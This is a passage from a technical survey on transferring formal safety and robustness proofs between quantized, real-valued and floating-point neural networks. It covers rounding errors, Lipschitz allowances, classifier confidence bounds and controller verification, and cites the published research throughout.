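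The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.125, falls back to 0 at x = 0.25, and stays there. Suppose q rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 0.25 and stores everything else exactly, which takes only three fractional bits and enough integer bits. The three terms are 1, −1 and 0 at the grid point 0.25, and 2, −3 and 1 at 0.5. They sum to 0 at both points, and also at 0, 0.75 and 1, so q always outputs 0.

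A verifier would correctly prove that the output of q is at most 0.1, with a margin of 0.1. The two networks agree at all five grid points, so comparing them there gives a distance of 0 and transfers the proof to f at those points only. At 0.125, which is off the grid, f outputs 0.5, five times the limit.

More bits for the weights or hidden values wouldn't help, because q already stores them exactly. A finer input grid would catch this peak, but a narrower peak would fit between its points.

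How much this matters depends on where the inputs come from. A digital camera delivers 8-bit pixels, so its images lie on the grid and a proof for the grid points covers them, unless a later step such as resizing produces other values. Distances, angles and speeds can fall between grid points. Murray gives the example of HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset whose inputs do not lie on a grid.

### Covering the points in between

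One repair is to include the rounding of the inputs in the definition of d. If r(x) is the grid point to which x rounds, then

$$d = \sup_{x \in H} \lVert f(x) - q(r(x)) \rVert.$$

In the example, this gives d = 0.5, which exceeds the margin of 0.1, so the rule correctly prevents the transfer of the proof. The layer-by-layer Lipschitz formula works with this definition if its first term, ε₀, includes the rounding of the inputs.

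The other repair keeps the grid bound and adds an allowance for the distance to the nearest grid point. Let D_grid be a bound on the difference at the grid points, s the grid step, and L a Lipschitz constant of f. By the triangle inequality,

$$\lVert f(x) - q(r(x)) \rVert \le \lVert f(x) - f(r(x)) \rVert + \lVert f(r(x)) - q(r(x)) \rVert \le L\,\frac{s}{2} + D_{\text{grid}}.$$

In the example, the steepest slope of f is 4 and half the grid step is 0.125. The bound is 4 × 0.125 + 0 = 0.5, which is exact.

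The formula needs some care in use:

- Like the margin of q, D_grid must include any grid points just outside the region to which inputs in it round. L must be valid up to those points too.
- The inputs must lie within the range that q can represent. Otherwise clamping can move them by more than half a step.
- With several inputs, the formula stays the same in the maximum norm, because no coordinate moves by more than s/2. In the Euclidean norm, n inputs can together move by √n · s/2, which for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image is 28 times as far.

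The small two-input network from the QEBVerif paper shows the size of the correction. Its greatest difference on the 49 grid points was 0.152. Now let the inputs be any real numbers that round to those points. The grid points are 1/15 apart on the scale of f, so an input moves by at most 1/30. Multiplying the matrix norms gives L = 1.5, which adds 0.05. The slopes of f itself give a better constant. Where both hidden neurons are on,

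$$f = -0.13x_1 + 0.50x_2,$$

so L = 0.13 + 0.50 = 0.63. Where only the first neuron is on, the slopes are smaller. The allowance is then 0.63/30 = 0.021, and the total is 0.173. This is again exact, because inputs near one corner of the cell around (6, 8) come as close to a difference of 0.173 as one likes.

A deep network can need a much larger allowance. If seven layers each have norm 2, the product of their norms is 128. Half a step of an 8-bit pixel is 1/510, so the allowance is 128/510, or about 0.25, even if f and q agree on the grid. A Lipschitz constant that holds only near the input region is usually smaller, though it takes more work to compute.

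### Separate boxes for the two inputs

The zonotope method of Debbas and colleagues covers the gap between a real input x and its rounded value r(x) without a separate allowance. It passes a box containing every real input in the region through f, and a second box, made by rounding the corners of the first to the grid, through q. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if x is in the first box, r(x) is in the second. The boxes have independent noise terms, so the final bound holds for every pairing of a real input with a quantized one, including the pairs that matter, x with r(x).

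The bound also covers pairs that can't occur, such as a real input at one end of the region and a quantized input at the other. Suppose f(x) = x for inputs between 0 and 1, and q rounds x to the nearest multiple of 0.25. The outputs then differ by at most 0.125, and the Lipschitz allowance gives exactly that. With separate boxes, both outputs range from 0 to 1, so the bound is 1.

The two networks can also share the input noise, which covers the gap without independent boxes. The input of q is then the input of f plus a rounding error of up to half a step. In this one-line example, the shared part cancels and the bound is 0.125 again, but sharing hardly changed the bounds on the ACAS Xu networks.

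### Rounding the inputs of the original network too

Jia and Rinard avoid the gap by running a modified network that rounds each input to a grid point before passing it to the original network. The network in the counterexample would then output 0 for every input, and the grid comparison would be enough.

The proof covers f with rounded inputs, which is a different function from f, so someone has to check that the rounded network still performs its task well. ACAS Xu is a favourable case. Its networks approximate a lookup table, and Jia and Rinard chose the grid so that rounding doesn't change a network's output at any table entry. Between entries, the rounded network returns its output for the nearest entry. Earlier simulations had found that using the nearest entry in the table itself gives effective collision-avoidance advice. The rounding step added about 2% to the running time.

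### The program is a third network

The floating-point program p uses the same weights as f but rounds after almost every operation, so its results can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards leaves 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1.

In theory, p can be a very different function from f. In real arithmetic, a network whose activation function leaves its input unchanged can compute only a linear function plus a constant. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that in floating point, rounding alone lets such networks reproduce any function on the representable inputs between −1 and 1, up to the rounding of the function's values.

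The quantized network mostly avoids this problem. Integer sums are exact and don't depend on order, provided that nothing overflows, so a verifier can model the integer program exactly. Once the proof is transferred from q to f, however, it covers a real-valued function that no ordinary device computes.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the difference between f and p can invalidate proofs. They trained image classifiers to be robust and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that assumes the network runs in real arithmetic. They darkened each test image until the verifier could only just prove the network robust around it, then looked for a nearby image that the actual program classified differently. They tried 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same network. In 82 of the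 320 cases, they found an image that contradicted the proof.

These cases were chosen so that their proofs had almost no margin, and even a tiny difference between f and p was enough for the search to succeed. The result therefore doesn't show how often a proof about an ordinary image fails. The search succeeded in 8 of 64 cases on one implementation and in 32 on another, which used a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors.

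It was harder to get a false proof from CROWN, an incomplete verifier, because its looser bounds acted as an accidental safety margin. CROWN proved the network robust around 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and around none of the darkened ones. Such a margin can't replace a bound on the rounding error, as Murray's altered networks with the added millions showed. Jia and Rinard also got false proofs from CROWN once they could choose the weights, and for the same reason they warn against verifying a slightly larger perturbation and hoping that the difference covers the rounding.

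### A certificate that allows for rounding

A proof about p also has to allow for the distance between the outputs of f and p, as Murray's 2026 certificate does for classifiers. The certificate starts from the predicted class's lead over a competing class, which is the difference between their outputs. Running the program gives its lead at the original input x. The certificate then has to show that the lead stays positive at every representable input x′ within distance ε of x.

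A Lipschitz constant of p would settle this directly, but p rounds its values and so, like q, has none. The proof therefore crosses over to f, which does have a Lipschitz constant, and then comes back:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{lead}_p(x') &\ge \mathrm{lead}_f(x') - E_{\text{ball}} \\
&\ge \mathrm{lead}_f(x) - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{ball}} \\
&\ge \mathrm{lead}_p(x) - E_{\text{centre}} - L\varepsilon - E_{\text{ball}}.
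\end{aligned}
$$

L limits how fast the lead of f can change. E_centre bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E_ball bounds it at every permitted x′. If the last line is positive for every competing class, the program's answer can't change.

Murray bounds the rounding error layer by layer, much as the Lipschitz formula does for quantization. The main difference is that fixed-point rounding moves a value by at most half a step, whatever its size, while floating-point rounding moves it by a fraction of its size. The recursion therefore also has to track how large the values can get. Leaving out the biases and a tiny term for numbers close to zero, it is

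$$D_i = \lVert W_i \rVert D_{i-1} + \kappa_i \,\lVert\, |W_i| \,\rVert\,(r_{i-1} + D_{i-1}), \qquad D_0 = 0.$$

D_i bounds the rounding error after layer i, r_i bounds the size of that layer's values in f, and |W| is the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The norms are Euclidean. The factor κ is roughly (n + 1)u for a layer with n inputs, where u is the largest relative error of one operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, u is about 0.00000006, so κ is about 0.0002 for a layer with 3,072 inputs. Before applying the bound to each layer, the method also checks that no value can overflow.

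### How much margin the rounding uses up

Murray tested the certificate on six networks. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified as robust, whether or not the network classified them correctly. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, with 62 classes in one version and 47 in the other.

| Network | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, worst-case allowance | 32-bit, partly measured allowance |
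|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The last column uses a second run of the same network in 64-bit arithmetic, where the rounding errors are negligible. Comparing the two runs at x measures the 32-bit error at that input, and the sizes of the hidden values in the 64-bit run tighten the bound for the surrounding inputs. The same approach might help with quantization, since one can also run f and q at the centre of a region and measure their difference.

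CIFAR-10 loses far more certificates than the others because its inputs are 207 times the size of the perturbation, against 35 times for EMNIST. The rounding allowance grows with the size of the inputs, while Lε, the part of the lead that the perturbation itself can use up, grows with the perturbation. Murray found that the ratio of the average rounding allowance to the average Lε was 0.08 for the 62-class EMNIST network, 0.17 for a HIGGS network with 512 neurons per layer, and 1.09 for CIFAR-10. Allowing for rounding therefore more than doubled the lead that the CIFAR-10 network needed. Network size doesn't explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, because the two networks have the same architecture.

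Precision matters even more. In 64-bit arithmetic, the allowance didn't cost a single certificate. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing.

These losses come from a worst-case bound. The actual rounding errors are probably much smaller, since Murray searched for false certificates at the standard perturbation sizes and found them only in the deliberately altered networks.

### Which program does the bound describe?

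Murray's bound assumes standard rounding to the nearest value and an activation function, such as ReLU, that adds no rounding error. It holds for any order of summation within a layer, which matters because the order can change with the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. It does not cover specialised kernels that combine several operations, or accelerators that work at reduced precision.

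In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built classifiers designed to behave differently depending on the precision or the order of summation. One had a test accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when it processed ten images at a time instead of one. None of the verifiers they tested caught all the manipulated networks. Normal training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but because one can exist, a bound on the distance between f and p has to specify the arithmetic it assumes.

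### From q through f to the program

Murray's certificate needs two rounding allowances because it starts from the program's own lead at x. A proof transferred from q starts from the margin of q, which already covers the whole region, so it needs the allowance for p only once. Let M be a lower bound on that margin and D_float an upper bound on the distance between f and p over the region. For any input x that the program can receive and any unsafe output u,

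$$
\begin{aligned}
\lVert p(x) - u \rVert \ge{}& \lVert q(r(x)) - u \rVert - \lVert q(r(x)) - f(r(x)) \rVert \\
&- \lVert f(r(x)) - f(x) \rVert - \lVert f(x) - p(x) \rVert \\
\ge{}& M - D_{\text{grid}} - L\,\frac{s}{2} - D_{\text{float}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

If the last line is positive, the program is safe. Without the final term, the same chain proves that f is safe at every real input in the region. The program's inputs lie on their own grid, the floating-point numbers, but they need no separate argument because they are real numbers and the proof covers f at every real input in the region.

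For the small two-input network, D_grid is 0.152, the allowance for points off the grid is 0.021, and 32-bit rounding adds less than 0.000001. Interval analysis showed that q never outputs more than 0.4375, so the property "at most 0.62" has a margin of at least 0.1825. This exceeds the total of 0.173, so the property holds for q, for f and for the program. For "at most 0.6", the guaranteed margin is 0.1625, which is enough for the grid points but not for the real inputs between them.

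## How does the comparison work for a classifier?

A classifier's output is safe when the right class has the highest score, whatever the exact scores are. If a verifier has proved that q assigns every input in the region to class c, the proof carries over to f as long as f scores c above every other class on those inputs.

### Twice the output distance

Write q_c(x) and f_c(x) for the scores that the two networks give class c, and q_j(x) and f_j(x) for those of a rival class j. Suppose that no score differs between the networks by more than d, the output distance in the maximum norm. In the worst case, f scores c lower than q does by d and scores the rival higher by d, so

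$$f_c(x) - f_j(x) \ge (q_c(x) - d) - (q_j(x) + d) = (q_c(x) - q_j(x)) - 2d.$$

The gap between two scores therefore shrinks by at most 2d. If the smallest gap between q's score for c and its score for any other class, over all inputs in the region, exceeds 2d, then f also assigns the whole region to c. This is the general rule with half the smallest gap as the margin. If d bounds the error in the Euclidean norm, the gap shrinks by at most √2·d, because the two scores can't both be off by d.

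The required gap of 2d can't be reduced if d is all we know. If q scores two classes at 1.0 and 0.6 and d is 0.2, f might score both at 0.8. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) states the 2d condition for q's scores at a single input. It also shows that the gap between the two highest scores is essentially the only measure of confidence whose thresholds pick out exactly the inputs whose predicted class could change under an error of a given size. The probability of the top class, for instance, doesn't do this because it also depends on classes whose scores are too low to win.

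*When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) gives a condition of this kind for the opposite direction, from f to q. It concerns whether advice computed on f, such as how an applicant could turn a refusal into an approval, still works on q.

### Bounding the change in the gap

The 2d test assumes that the two scores move in opposite directions, but often they don't. Both scores are computed from the same hidden neurons, so an error in a neuron's value pushes them the same way if its weights to both scores have the same sign. For example, if f added 100 to every score of q, d would be 100 but the gaps between scores would be unchanged.

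It is therefore better to bound the change in the gap itself:

$$\Delta_j = \sup_{x \in H} \big[(q_c(x) - q_j(x)) - (f_c(x) - f_j(x))\big].$$

The proof transfers if, for every rival j, the smallest gap between c and j on q exceeds Δ_j. This test passes whenever the first does. The expression in brackets equals (q_c − f_c) − (q_j − f_j), and neither difference is larger than d in absolute value, so Δ_j is at most 2d.

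Suppose the smallest gap is 0.5 and d is 0.3. The first test needs a gap above 0.6 and fails. If an analysis shows that the gap shrinks by at most 0.35, f still has a gap of at least 0.15 and the proof carries over. (A loose upper bound on Δ_j can come out above twice the bound on d, in which case one keeps the smaller number.)

The merged network of Cooke and colleagues can compute this if its last layer is changed to output the difference between the two gaps for each rival. Baninajjar, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Relative Safety Margins for Neural Network Twins*, bound the same quantity with linear programming. They compare the ratio between the probabilities of two classes across the two networks. After taking logarithms, this comparison reduces to the difference between the score gaps. They also found that bounding each network's gap separately lost a lot of precision.

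Baninajjar and colleagues test whether one of two networks has a gap at least as large as the other's at every input near an image. If f passes this test against q, every robustness proof about q on that region transfers to f without requiring a margin. They ran the test on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with seven layers of 200 neurons and weights at precisions down to 4 bits. They conclude that compressing a network typically makes its decisions less secure, and they explicitly reject the more reassuring reading of Duncan and colleagues. This is bad for anyone deploying q, but it helps in transferring a proof from q to f, because f then typically has the larger gaps. Their method doesn't cover rounded hidden values.

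### Why one score is not enough

For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues bound the error only in the score of the class that f predicts at the centre of the region. This bound alone is not enough to transfer a safety proof from q to f. Suppose that at another point in the region, both networks give this class a score of 1.0, but a second class scores 0.5 in q and 1.5 in f. The error in the first class's score is zero and q favours that class by 0.5, but f chooses the second class.

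Running the analysis for every class fixes this. If q_j − f_j lies between l_j and u_j for each class j, the gap between c and j shrinks by at most u_c − l_j. For example, if the interval is 0.1 to 0.3 for c and 0 to 0.2 for j, the gap shrinks by at most 0.3, whereas the 2d test would allow for 0.6.

### An early theorem about the input radius

Elthakeb, Pilligundla and colleagues (2019), in *Divide and Conquer*, took a different route and subtracted the quantization error from the radius of the certified input region. Let L be the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and let Δ be the layers' quantization errors added up as in the layer-by-layer Lipschitz formula. Let r be half the distance between the ideal outputs for two classes, which they set at 1/2 for outputs that are probabilities. Their theorem has two parts:

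- If q classifies x perfectly, q gives the same answer for every perturbation smaller than (r − 2Δ)/L.
- If f classifies x perfectly, q gives that answer for every perturbation smaller than (r − 5Δ)/L.

Both parts certify the quantized network. The second infers from f to q, using f's output at one input to draw a conclusion about q around that input.

The same quantities also give a safe radius for f. If q classifies x perfectly, then f(x) is within Δ of the ideal output. A perturbation changes f's output by at most L times the perturbation's size, so f is safe up to (r − Δ)/L. This result is of little use, because running f once at x and finding a perfect classification gives the larger radius r/L without using q.

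The theorem is also looser than necessary. Elthakeb and colleagues bound the distance between f and q by 3Δ, but the argument behind that formula supports a bound of Δ. Using Δ changes the 5 in the theorem's second part to 1. For r = 0.5, Δ = 0.05 and L = 4, the radius grows from 0.0625 to 0.1125.

Two assumptions limit what the theorem guarantees in practice. The first is that the network classifies "perfectly", meaning that it gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1. A softmax output (the usual way of turning scores into probabilities) never reaches 1. The second concerns the Lipschitz constants, which the experiments estimate as the largest ratios found among samples. The true constants may be larger, which would make the certified radius too big.

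### The highest confidence at which the networks disagree

A classifier doesn't need a bound on the scores or gaps if one can find out directly how confident q can be when f disagrees with it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, compute this number. They define q's confidence in class c as its gap to the strongest rival:

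$$C_q(x) = q_c(x) - \max_{j \ne c} q_j(x).$$

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's QEF ("Quantized Error compared to Floating-Point") bound, β_c, is the highest confidence q has in c on any input that q assigns to c and f assigns to another class. Whenever q chooses c with a confidence above β_c, f chooses c too. So if a verifier proves that q's confidence in c exceeds β_c throughout a region, f is robust on that region too. Their paper instead applies the bound to single inputs as they arrive at a device.

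The QEF bound β_c is never larger than the other two thresholds. Where the networks disagree, f scores some rival class j at least as high as c, while q scores c above j by at least q's confidence. The gap between the two scores therefore differs between the networks by at least that confidence, so β_c is at most the largest Δ_j, which is at most 2d. No threshold below β_c is safe, because the networks disagree on inputs where q's confidence equals β_c or comes arbitrarily close to it.

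A small network from their paper shows the three thresholds side by side. With its second input fixed at 0, the scores of f are

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9x - 0.63), \qquad f_2(x) = 0.01.$$

So f chooses class 1 when x is above 0.711. The 4-bit version rounds the weight 0.9 to 14/15, and rounds x and the hidden value to multiples of 1/15. All inputs from 0.7 to 0.767 round to 11/15, where q's first score is 1/15, or 0.067. Between 0.7 and 0.711, then, q chooses class 1 with a confidence of 0.057 while f chooses class 2. The networks agree everywhere else, which gives these thresholds for class 1:

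| Test | Confidence that q must exceed | Inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the output distance | 0.187 | x from 0.833 |
| Change in the gap | 0.093 | x from 0.767 |
| QEF bound | 0.057 | x from 0.767 |

For class 2 the QEF bound is 0, because f agrees every time q chooses class 2.

### Computing the bound for all inputs

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen maximize the confidence over every possible input, not just a region around one image. Their tool, CoMPAQt, encodes both networks in one mixed-integer linear program. The constraints are that q must score c at least β higher than every other class, and f must score some other class at least as high as c. The tool looks for the largest β that satisfies both constraints.

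An exact encoding of a b-bit neuron needs b + 2 binary variables: b for the steps of the rounding staircase and two for the clamp. CoMPAQt encloses the staircase in a parallelogram whose edges lie half a rounding step above and below the straight line, so it needs only the two clamp variables. If a neuron can't reach its upper limit, one variable is enough. If it can, but cutting the corner would add an error below 0.1, a trapezoid also needs only one.

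The program also contains bounds on the difference between each neuron in f and the corresponding neuron in q, similar to those in differential analysis. These bounds affect the result most. For a 16-bit network on credit data, the computed bound was 5.54 without them and 0.23 with them.

The solver stops after 1.5 hours per class. The value it returns may be higher than the true QEF bound, but never lower, so it is still safe to use. Since the program lets q's input differ from f's by up to half a step, the result also covers real inputs between the grid points.

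CoMPAQt describes f in exact real arithmetic, despite the word "floating-point" in the title, so its bound strictly applies to f and not to the program that runs it. Jia and Rinard used floating-point rounding to contradict proofs from MIPVerify, the verifier that CoMPAQt extends. The quantized network also isn't integer-only, because it keeps its biases and sums in floating point.

### How often the confidence is high enough

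The next table covers three classifiers, each with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and quantized after training. Adult predicts whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, and Credit predicts whether a client will default. The agreement column shows how many test inputs both networks classify the same way, and the last column shows for how many of those the QEF bound proves the agreement.

| Network | Bits | Average QEF bound | Networks agree | Agreement proved |
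|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8 | 1.47 | 98.69% | 64.05% |
| Adult | 12 | 0.11 | 99.94% | 96.27% |
| Adult | 16 | 0.007 | 99.99% | 99.67% |
| Credit | 8 | 0.93 | 99.82% | 80.75% |
| Credit | 12 | 0.08 | 99.99% | 99.04% |
| Credit | 16 | 0.005 | 100% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | 8 | 1.85 | 98.66% | 13.95% |
| MNIST | 12 | 0.16 | 99.91% | 90.98% |
| MNIST | 16 | 0.012 | 99.99% | 99.42% |

At 8 bits, the MNIST networks agree on nearly every test image, but the bound proves agreement for only one in seven. The bound must hold for every possible image, and most possible images look like noise rather than digits. A bound computed only for the region that a proof covers could be much lower, but it would have to be recomputed for each region.

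These are also percentages of single inputs. A robustness proof transfers only if q's confidence exceeds the bound at every input in a region. A smaller percentage of regions than of single images will pass, and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen don't measure it.

Training with quantization in mind seems to help. For a convolutional network on the Adult data, the average 8-bit bound fell from 1.23 to 0.62, and the share of test inputs with proven agreement rose from 59.59% to 81.38%.

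### Correcting the answers that might be wrong

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the bounds to build a classifier that always returns f's answer without always running f. Their method, adaptive precision refinement, starts with the version with the fewest bits. If that version's confidence exceeds its bound, the classifier returns its answer. Otherwise the classifier moves to the next version whose bound is below the current confidence, or runs f if there is none.

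Suppose the bounds for some class are 10 at 8 bits, 5 at 12 bits and 1 at 16 bits, and the 8-bit network predicts this class with confidence 2. The system skips the 12-bit network, whose confidence would probably not exceed 5, and runs the 16-bit one. If the 16-bit network's confidence exceeds its bound for the class it predicts, the system returns that class. Otherwise, it returns f's prediction.

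The combined system gives the same class as f on every input, including unusual ones such as digits blurred or covered with artificial snow, so a robustness proof about f applies unchanged to the combined system. In the experiments, these unusual inputs took about as much computation as ordinary ones.

They estimate computation from the multiplications, assuming the work grows with the square of the number of bits. An 8-bit pass takes 8² = 64 units and a 32-bit floating-point pass takes 24² = 576, since only 24 of its bits take part in the multiplication. Starting at 8 bits, the system used 4.27 times less computation than f on average and 2.1 times more than the plain 8-bit network. On MNIST, starting at 12 bits took less computation because the 8-bit network so rarely gave a conclusive result. The estimate leaves out memory, and the device has to store every version of the network, including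 f.

For devices that can't store f, a second method uses only low-precision networks. It trains several networks for the same task, quantizes them, and runs them in turn until one exceeds its own bound. For 8-bit networks on the Credit data, the share of test inputs on which this happened rose from 94.83% with one network to 99.97% with four. Exceeding the bound guarantees only that a quantized network gives the same answer as its own original. The later networks' originals come from separate training runs and may disagree with f, so only the first network, which was quantized from f, can guarantee f's answer.

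Rare disagreements can have large effects when one decision affects the next. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen simulated 10,000 aircraft encounters in which small networks gave one advisory per second for 300 seconds. The 8-bit networks led the aircraft an average of 72,104 feet (over 13 miles) away from the path it would have taken with f, and the 16-bit networks led it 4,669 feet away. A version of adaptive refinement kept the aircraft exactly on f's path with about a sixth of the computation for multiplication.

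### Choosing the precision to keep the winner

One can choose the number of bits so that quantization causes no disagreements, instead of measuring them afterwards. In *Towards Bit-Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers*, Ben Khalifa and Martel (2025) look for the lowest precision at which the class that f predicts still has the highest score, even if the scores themselves change. They use known error bounds for dot products (the sums of weights times inputs in each neuron) to turn this requirement into an optimization problem. The result doesn't depend on a particular number format, and they state that it holds for all inputs.

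If two networks always choose the same class, any robustness proof about one also holds for the other without a margin. A proof that the winning score leads by a certain amount would still need a margin.

Slides by Ben Khalifa (2026), *Quantification of Neural Networks on Fixed-Point Architectures with Formal Guarantees*, show how such precision constraints work when the goal is to keep the output error below a maximum, and note that integer constraints can also preserve the winning class. For a layer with n inputs no larger than 1, the weights need at least ⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 more fractional bits than the layer's output, which is six more for 50 inputs. The inputs need extra bits in the same way. Because they are the previous layer's outputs, the requirement grows from the last layer back to the first. A solver then finds the smallest total number of bits. The examples are small, with at most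 about 13,000 weights and biases.

Changing the weights usually moves the boundary between two classes at least slightly, and the networks disagree on the inputs between the old boundary and the new one. A guarantee about all inputs therefore can't include every near-tie. It needs either a minimum gap in f or a finite set of inputs away from the boundary.

### Inputs with low confidence

In the small 4-bit example, q rounds every input from 0.7 to 0.767 to the same grid point, so they all get the same scores. But f assigns those up to 0.711 to class 2 and the rest to class 1. No test based only on q's output can separate these two groups, whatever its threshold. A verifier could correctly prove that q assigns every input from 0.7 to 1 to class 1, but the result transfers to f only for inputs from 0.767 upwards.

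Using more bits narrows this band but doesn't eliminate it. The region covered by a robustness proof overlaps the band when it extends almost to q's decision boundary, where q's confidence is close to zero. The proof may still carry over for a smaller region. The rest of the region requires checking f itself, either by verifying it on the low-confidence inputs or by evaluating it on the running device when such an input arrives.

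Kiselev (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, counts how many predictions flip within a low-confidence band along the boundary. This measures the damage on the sampled inputs but doesn't prove anything about the inputs between them. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* describes a practical remedy similar to adaptive refinement, but without a proven threshold, which sends the quarter of inputs with the smallest gaps to the full-precision network. On three fine-tuned models, this recovered 85% to 93% of the accuracy lost to quantization, using an estimated 47% of the compute needed to run the full-precision network on every input. The cut-off is a percentile of the gaps in a validation sample, so the two networks can still assign different classes to an input above it.

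## Does the transfer work for a network that controls a physical system?

A safety proof about a controller can carry over from q to f, but comparing d with the output margin at a single step is not enough. A controller reads the state of a physical system, such as the gap to the car ahead, and its output changes that state. If f's output differs slightly from q's, the next state will too. From the second step on, the two networks therefore receive different inputs, and d limits the difference between their outputs only when their inputs are the same.

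We can avoid this problem by following only the trajectory that f produces. At every state x along it, f(x) = q(x) + e, with the error e no larger than d. The system under f therefore behaves exactly like the system under q with a disturbance of at most d added to each control action. If a verifier proves that q keeps the system safe under every sequence of such disturbances, f keeps it safe too.

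### When errors stay bounded

Take a system whose state is a single number:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t + u_t.$$

Without control (u = 0), the state grows by half at every step. Suppose q(x) = −x, so that under q the state halves at every step, and suppose d = 0.1. Under f, the state follows

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + e_t, \qquad |e_t| \le 0.1.$$

If both trajectories start from the same state, they are at most 0.1 apart after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three. They never get more than 0.2 apart, because each step halves the old error before adding a new one. In general, if the loop under q multiplies the state by k, the gap after t steps is at most

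$$d\,(1 + |k| + |k|^2 + \dots + |k|^{t-1}).$$

This stays below d/(1 − |k|) if |k| is less than 1, and otherwise grows without limit. Here are the bounds for four controllers, all with d = 0.1:

| Controller q(x) | k | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −x | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| −0.6x | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 1 |
| −0.5x | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | none |
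| −0.3x | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 4,550 | none |

The bounds can't be improved, because f might always output 0.1 more than q. With the first controller, the state under f would then settle at 0.2 instead of 0. So a proof that q drives the state to exactly zero does not transfer to f, but a proof that q keeps the state within certain limits may.

It matters that k describes the whole loop, because bounding the two parts separately ignores that the controller counteracts the growth of errors. The physical system multiplies an error by 1.5 and the first controller multiplies it by 1. Adding these gives a factor of 2.5 per step and a bound of about 636 after 10 steps. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* avoids this by unrolling the loop and proving that the result as a whole is Lipschitz continuous. This method suits f better than q, because q's rounding causes jumps.

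### How much disturbance the loop tolerates

For a controller, the relevant margin is the largest control disturbance under which the closed loop stays safe. Suppose the state starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and must stay between −1 and 1. With q(x) = −x and no disturbance, the state after one step is at most 0.25 in size. A disturbance of 0.75 could bring it to 1, which is still safe, but a second disturbance of the same size could then take it to 1.25.

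The loop actually tolerates disturbances of up to 0.5. From any state between −1 and 1, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in absolute value, so the state never leaves that range. With disturbances of 0.6, the state can go from 0.5 to 0.85 and then to 1.025, which is unsafe. For the controller with k = 1, the tolerance shrinks the longer the system runs, from 0.05 for 10 steps to 0.005 for 100 and zero for an unlimited time.

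A barrier certificate can establish such a tolerance without computing any trajectories. It is a function B of the state that is positive on unsafe states and at most zero on the initial ones. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, also require that for some constant λ between 0 and 1, the next value of B is at most λ times the current one from every safe state. A trajectory that starts with B at or below zero then stays there. To allow for a control error of up to D, one can demand some slack in this condition:

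$$B\big(F(x, q(x))\big) - \lambda B(x) \le -L_B L_u D.$$

F gives the next state, L_B is a Lipschitz constant of B, and L_u bounds how much a change in the control action can change the next state. In the example, B(x) = |x| − 1 and λ = 0.5, so the left side is exactly −0.5. Both constants are 1, so the certificate tolerates errors of up to 0.5, which is the true limit. Lv and colleagues repair certificates after a new obstacle appears, not after the controller changes, but anyone with a certificate for q can check it for this slack.

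The bound d has to cover every state that the loop can reach under f, but those states depend on d. To avoid this circularity, one chooses a region, computes d on it, and shows that disturbances up to d never push the state out. In the example, the region from −1 to 1 works for any d up to 0.5. A large region makes this harder, since the error bounds of Debbas and colleagues widened steeply as the region grew. Computing a separate bound for the states reachable at each step should give smaller bounds but requires more computation.

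Some verifiers can already model the disturbance. The system model in *Closing the Loop* (2026) includes a set of admissible perturbations, a time horizon, and the unsafe states at each step. If that set contains the effect of every control error up to D, a safety proof for q also holds for f over the same horizon.

### A smaller cruise controller in place of the original

Xiang and Shao did this kind of transfer in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, using a reduced network instead of a quantized one. They verified the reduced controller, and the result also holds for the original.

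The system is adaptive cruise control for the rear of two cars. A network reads the set speed, the desired time gap, the rear car's speed, and the distance and relative speed of the front car, and outputs an acceleration command every 0.01 seconds. When the front car brakes, the distance between the cars must stay above 10 + 1.4v for the next 3 seconds, where v is the rear car's speed. At the start, the front car is at position 94 to 96, the rear car is at 10 to 11, and both have speeds between 30 and 30.2.

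The original controller has five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the small one has two layers of 5. Merging the two networks into one that outputs their difference gave a distance of 1.0234. The analysis then repeats four steps for each of the 300 sampling intervals:

1. Compute the set of sensor readings that the current states can produce.
2. Pass this set through the small network.
3. Enlarge the resulting set of acceleration commands to allow for the distance between the networks.
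4. Compute every state that the cars can reach before the next sample under those commands.

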